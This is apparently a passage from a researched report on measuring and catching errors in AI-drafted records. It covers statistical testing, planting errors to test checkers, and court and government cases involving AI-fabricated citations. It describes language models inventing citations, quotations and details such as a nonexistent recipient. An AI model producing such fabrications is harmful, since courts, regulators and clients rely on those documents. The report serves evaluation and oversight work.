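A measured error rate of zero is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 unaltered statements, but the confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 8.2%. With no errors in 100 records, the upper limit is 3.7%, and a bank would need about 380 error-free records to lower it to 1%.

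Comparing two systems takes even more data. In the experiment by Torres and colleagues, policy hallucination fell from 5% with retrieval to 2% with the full system. If they tested each system on 100 records, the interval for the 5% rate would run from about 2% to 11% and overlap heavily with the interval for the 2% rate. A test would need nearly 600 separate records per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Running both systems on the same cases could reduce that number.

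These calculations assume that each item is independent. A bank learns less from a hundred claims in five records than from a hundred claims in a hundred records, because one misread document can cause several errors in the same draft. One solution is to draw whole records at random from the sample many times and see how much the error rate varies. Fox and colleagues did this with whole medical consultations.

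### Which errors matter most?

In a simple count, a wrong date and an invented recipient each count as one error. Severity weighting gives each error points according to the harm it could do. The table compares two hypothetical systems on 100 records.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, such as a deposit dated one day late | 9 | 2 |
| Serious errors, such as an invented recipient | 1 | 4 |
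| Total errors | 10 | 6 |
| Points if a serious error counts double | 11 | 10 |
| Points if a serious error counts five times as much | 14 | 22 |

System B looks better when all errors count equally or when serious errors count double, but System A looks better once a serious error counts more than about 2.3 times as much as a minor one. Nobody can derive the right weight from the data, so a report should give the number of errors at each level as well as any weighted total.

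The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its severity. *FinVerBench* cites staff guidance from the US securities regulator that no numerical threshold, such as the common 5% rule of thumb, is enough on its own to decide whether a misstatement matters. In the invented bank alert, the wrong total of $54,700 is about 15% too high but does not change the bank's reporting duties. Writing T3 as $10,100 instead of $9,800 is an error of only 3%, but it would make it appear that the bank had to file a currency transaction report.

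In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in AI-written notes from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. A bank could ask its investigators to rate errors this way, but they would need written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without such rules, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.177). With a written guide, kappa rose to 0.662, though part of the increase may be due to the different graders and larger number of cases in the second comparison. An independent clinician who applied the guide gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other three.

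### Planting errors and using a second checker

A bank can test its checker by planting errors in drafts that people have confirmed as correct. For the invented alert, one copy could give the total as $54,700, another could add "to his brother", and a third could cite policy TM-9. Making one change per copy shows which kinds of error the checker misses. The bank also needs to run the unaltered drafts through the checker as controls.

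Some test copies should leave out a fact. A draft that never mentions the sale of a restaurant may contain no false sentence, so it would get a perfect score under most of the error rates used in this field. Fox and colleagues gave model graders pairs of medical notes, one of them faulty, and measured how often the faulty note got the lower score. The graders got 79% to 94% of the pairs right when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would get 50% right.

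Listing the facts first and then looking for each one in the note worked better. The two methods that did this flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. (Fox works for a company that sells AI evaluation tools.) A bank's checker could check the draft for each of T1 to T6, K1 and K2 in the same way.

Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

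Planted errors can show which checker finds more errors, but not how often the drafting model makes them, because the tester decides how many to plant. Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to redo the first set because the models found those errors too easily. How closely the final set resembles the errors in real papers is unknown.

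Litvak's results also support measuring error rates with a different checker from the one that guided the repairs. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors, the repair checker finds 80, and the model fixes them all. The same checker will then report an error rate of zero, although 20 errors remain. A second checker that also finds 80% of errors, but misses different ones, would find about 16 of the 20, while one that misses the same errors would find none.

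The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The other systems together caught 22 of the 29 it missed. Running the same model three times caught no more errors, so a bank would gain more from adding a different checker than from rerunning the first. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

Adding checkers also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, but nobody established how many of its other comments were right. To measure the errors that remain after repair, a bank would still need people to compare a random sample of finished records with the evidence, including records that no checker flagged.

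## What happens when these errors reach courts, regulators and clients?

Outside controlled tests, people rarely compare a random sample of finished records with the evidence. Errors are usually found by someone with a reason to look, such as an opposing lawyer, a journalist or an academic who knows the supposed author's work.

### Forty-six hallucinations in a Florida appeal

In August 2026 a Florida appeals court sanctioned a lawyer over at least 46 AI hallucinations in two briefs. Judge Rothstein-Youakim describes them in *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2026). At least 31 were in the amended opening brief, where the lawyer cited or quoted real cases for claims they do not contain. For example, he used a case about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption to argue that Florida law protects people who buy property in good faith. A program that only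 checked whether the cases existed would have missed these errors.

U.S. Bank's lawyers pointed out two of the misused cases in their answer. The opposing lawyer then filed a reply with another 15 hallucinations, including a case that does not exist. The judges discovered the full extent of the problem when they reviewed the briefs themselves. In January they gave him four days to file a copy of every case he had cited, with the supporting passage highlighted.

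He did not respond for more than a month, then said he had not fully understood that AI tools can produce nonexistent citations. The court fined him $1,500, ordered him to pay the legal fees U.S. Bank incurred in answering the faulty brief, and referred him to the Florida Bar. He may not charge his clients for the fine or the fees.

His clients lost the appeal, but the court judged their case on corrected briefs. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a worse outcome for the defendant in a trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. After opposing counsel found false citations in the defendant's brief, the defendant's lawyer repeated the errors, and the court entered a default judgment against the defendant without deciding the merits.

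### A costs order in Ontario

In June 2026, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society, which regulates the province's lawyers. Law Times (2026), in *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs*, reports that this is the largest costs order over AI misuse by any Canadian court or tribunal. The lawyer was representing himself while trying to get his licence suspension lifted. *Lawyer admits to using AI, insufficiently verifying output* (Carolino, 2026) reports that he had relied on the chatbot Grok for research and drafting.

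The Law Society found the errors and set them out in a 15-page chart, according to a case summary on PYMNTS. An appendix to the ruling lists questions about individual citations, such as whether a cited decision exists or how a real rule or paragraph is relevant to the point. The Law Society Tribunal called the lawyer's irresponsible use of AI a "significantly aggravating factor". Its docket, *Shahryar Mazaheri*, lists a notice of appeal from July 2026, so the order may not be final.

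### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers on welfare. Emails released by the department show that the first check of Deloitte's report was narrow. Three days before Deloitte delivered the final version in July 2025, an official sent it a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and references, all of which concerned broken links or page numbers.

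Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the more serious errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In August an Australian Financial Review journalist asked the department about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them in six footnotes.

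Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contains neither the quotation nor those paragraphs.

The department then checked the references one by one. In one policy hallucination, the report cited sections 42UC to 42UO of Australia's social security law, which the department could not find. The check was inconsistent, because the reviewer noted in one entry that an ombudsman's report was No. 2 of 2017, not No. 3, but marked the same wrong number "Accurate" in another.

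Deloitte replaced the invented book in all six footnotes with one real book chapter but gave no page numbers, so a reader still cannot tell which passage supports each sentence. Deloitte also rejected a complaint that it had cited the legal scholar Terry Carney for a position he argues against, calling the conflict "largely academic". It could dispute what an article meant more easily than whether the invented book existed.

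In September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. A model that completes a partial reference can invent the missing details, much as it can invent the missing recipient in T6.

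The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587. Deloitte repaid this amount, less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte also corrected the references and the case summary but stood by its findings and recommendations.

Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that a Deloitte report on a Canadian province's shortage of nurses and doctors cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

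### Public policies with invented references

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later. At least 10% of the academic sources in its reference list were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). Several stages of official review, including Cabinet approval, had missed the fake sources before publication. The news outlet News24 found them, ITWeb reports, and an internal review then confirmed the problem. The government said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

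In the United States, a federal judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) notes that the invented citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. If a language model wrote them, that pattern would fit Naboulsi's finding that models fabricate more often when a prompt demands citations.

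### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him. Two national collections use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) covers the UK, and the legal website Courtready covers Canada.

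| Collection | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, worldwide | 2,334 by 23 November 2026 | Decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and a few where AI use was only alleged |
| Lee, UK | 100 in October 2026 | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations |
| Courtready, Canada | 168 by mid-June 2026 | Decisions about AI hallucinations |

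Charlotin's quarterly case counts fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall.

AI use in legal work seems to be growing, which supports his view. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rises while cases fall, the error rate per document has probably fallen too, unless the remaining errors are harder to spot.

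The recent figures may still rise. An earlier copy of Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, and the database grew by 879 over the next six months or so. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 decisions date from that period. The rest of the added cases were probably older decisions that he found later.

None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI. The 376 cases from the third quarter would be a 1% rate if courts had received 37,600 such documents, but 0.01% if they had received 3.76 million. A case also counts once whether it has one false citation or 46. Most importantly, as CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* points out, the data include only the errors that judges catch and write about.

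The counts are also a poor guide to who makes the most errors. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the UK entries and 81% of the Canadian ones. Lee warns that his figures do not establish how error rates compare between groups, because the figures depend on how many people in each group use AI and how closely others check their work.

### Why wrong totals surface less often

Most of the documented cases involve citations, partly because outsiders can check them. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free tool that, according to Hicks, matches citations against a database of more than 18 million. A wrong total in a bank record is easy to prove for anyone who has the transactions, but few people have access to them.

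| Error | What a checker needs | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| A court case that does not exist | A case database | Anyone |
| A real case that does not support the point | The text of the case and time to read it | Anyone |
| A total of $54,700 instead of $47,500 | Transactions T1 to T5 | The bank and the authorities |
| A wire "to his brother" | The full payment record | The banks involved and the authorities |

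Unlike a court filing, a suspicious activity report has no opponent who benefits from finding mistakes in it. US law forbids banks from telling customers about these reports, so the customer, who could most easily spot an invented detail such as a nonexistent brother, never sees it. Even if an investigator finds the error, the public is unlikely to hear about it. The small number of public cases about bank records is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

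Errors of meaning can escape notice in court too. Rothstein-Youakim quotes a federal appeals court's warning that inaccuracies may be more dangerous than fabrications in the long run, because lawyers and judges cannot always detect them by reading the document alone.

### Who is responsible, and what must they measure?

In the court cases, the people who filed the documents remained responsible for the errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules. One said he had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. A hurried review may therefore reduce the penalty without removing the lawyer's responsibility.

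The Florida Supreme Court (2026) amended its rules, effective 15 June, so that anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". In the U.S. Bank case, the appeals court held that the earlier rule already implied this. The new wording does not cover wrong totals, but it makes the signer responsible for every citation, so a low average error rate would not be enough.

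Ontario's tribunal treats unchecked AI output as a disciplinary matter. It suspended another lawyer for six months over a court document prepared with ChatGPT, according to Gardiner Roberts' *Lawyer receives 6 month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*. Three of the four cases linked in the document did not exist.

For US banks, the main guidance on models is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter the Federal Reserve issued with two other banking regulators in April 2026. It replaces the general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance. The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving".

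The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. In a system like the one Torres and colleagues built, the guidance could therefore cover a statistical program that ranks alerts, but would not cover the language model that writes the record or a rule-based verifier that checks it.

Under the guidance, banks should still use their general risk management practices to choose controls for tools it does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that generative AI is not exempt from supervision. The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. As of April, regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

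For brokers, FINRA's existing rules likewise cover generative AI.

For the models it covers, SR 26-2 recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes and having independent experts challenge the results. A bank could apply the same principles to its AI-written records, but it would have to choose the measures and acceptable error rates itself. SR 26-2 does not require a bank to measure citation validity, numerical inconsistency or unsupported assertions, or to include a field for "unknown", and it sets no maximum error rate.
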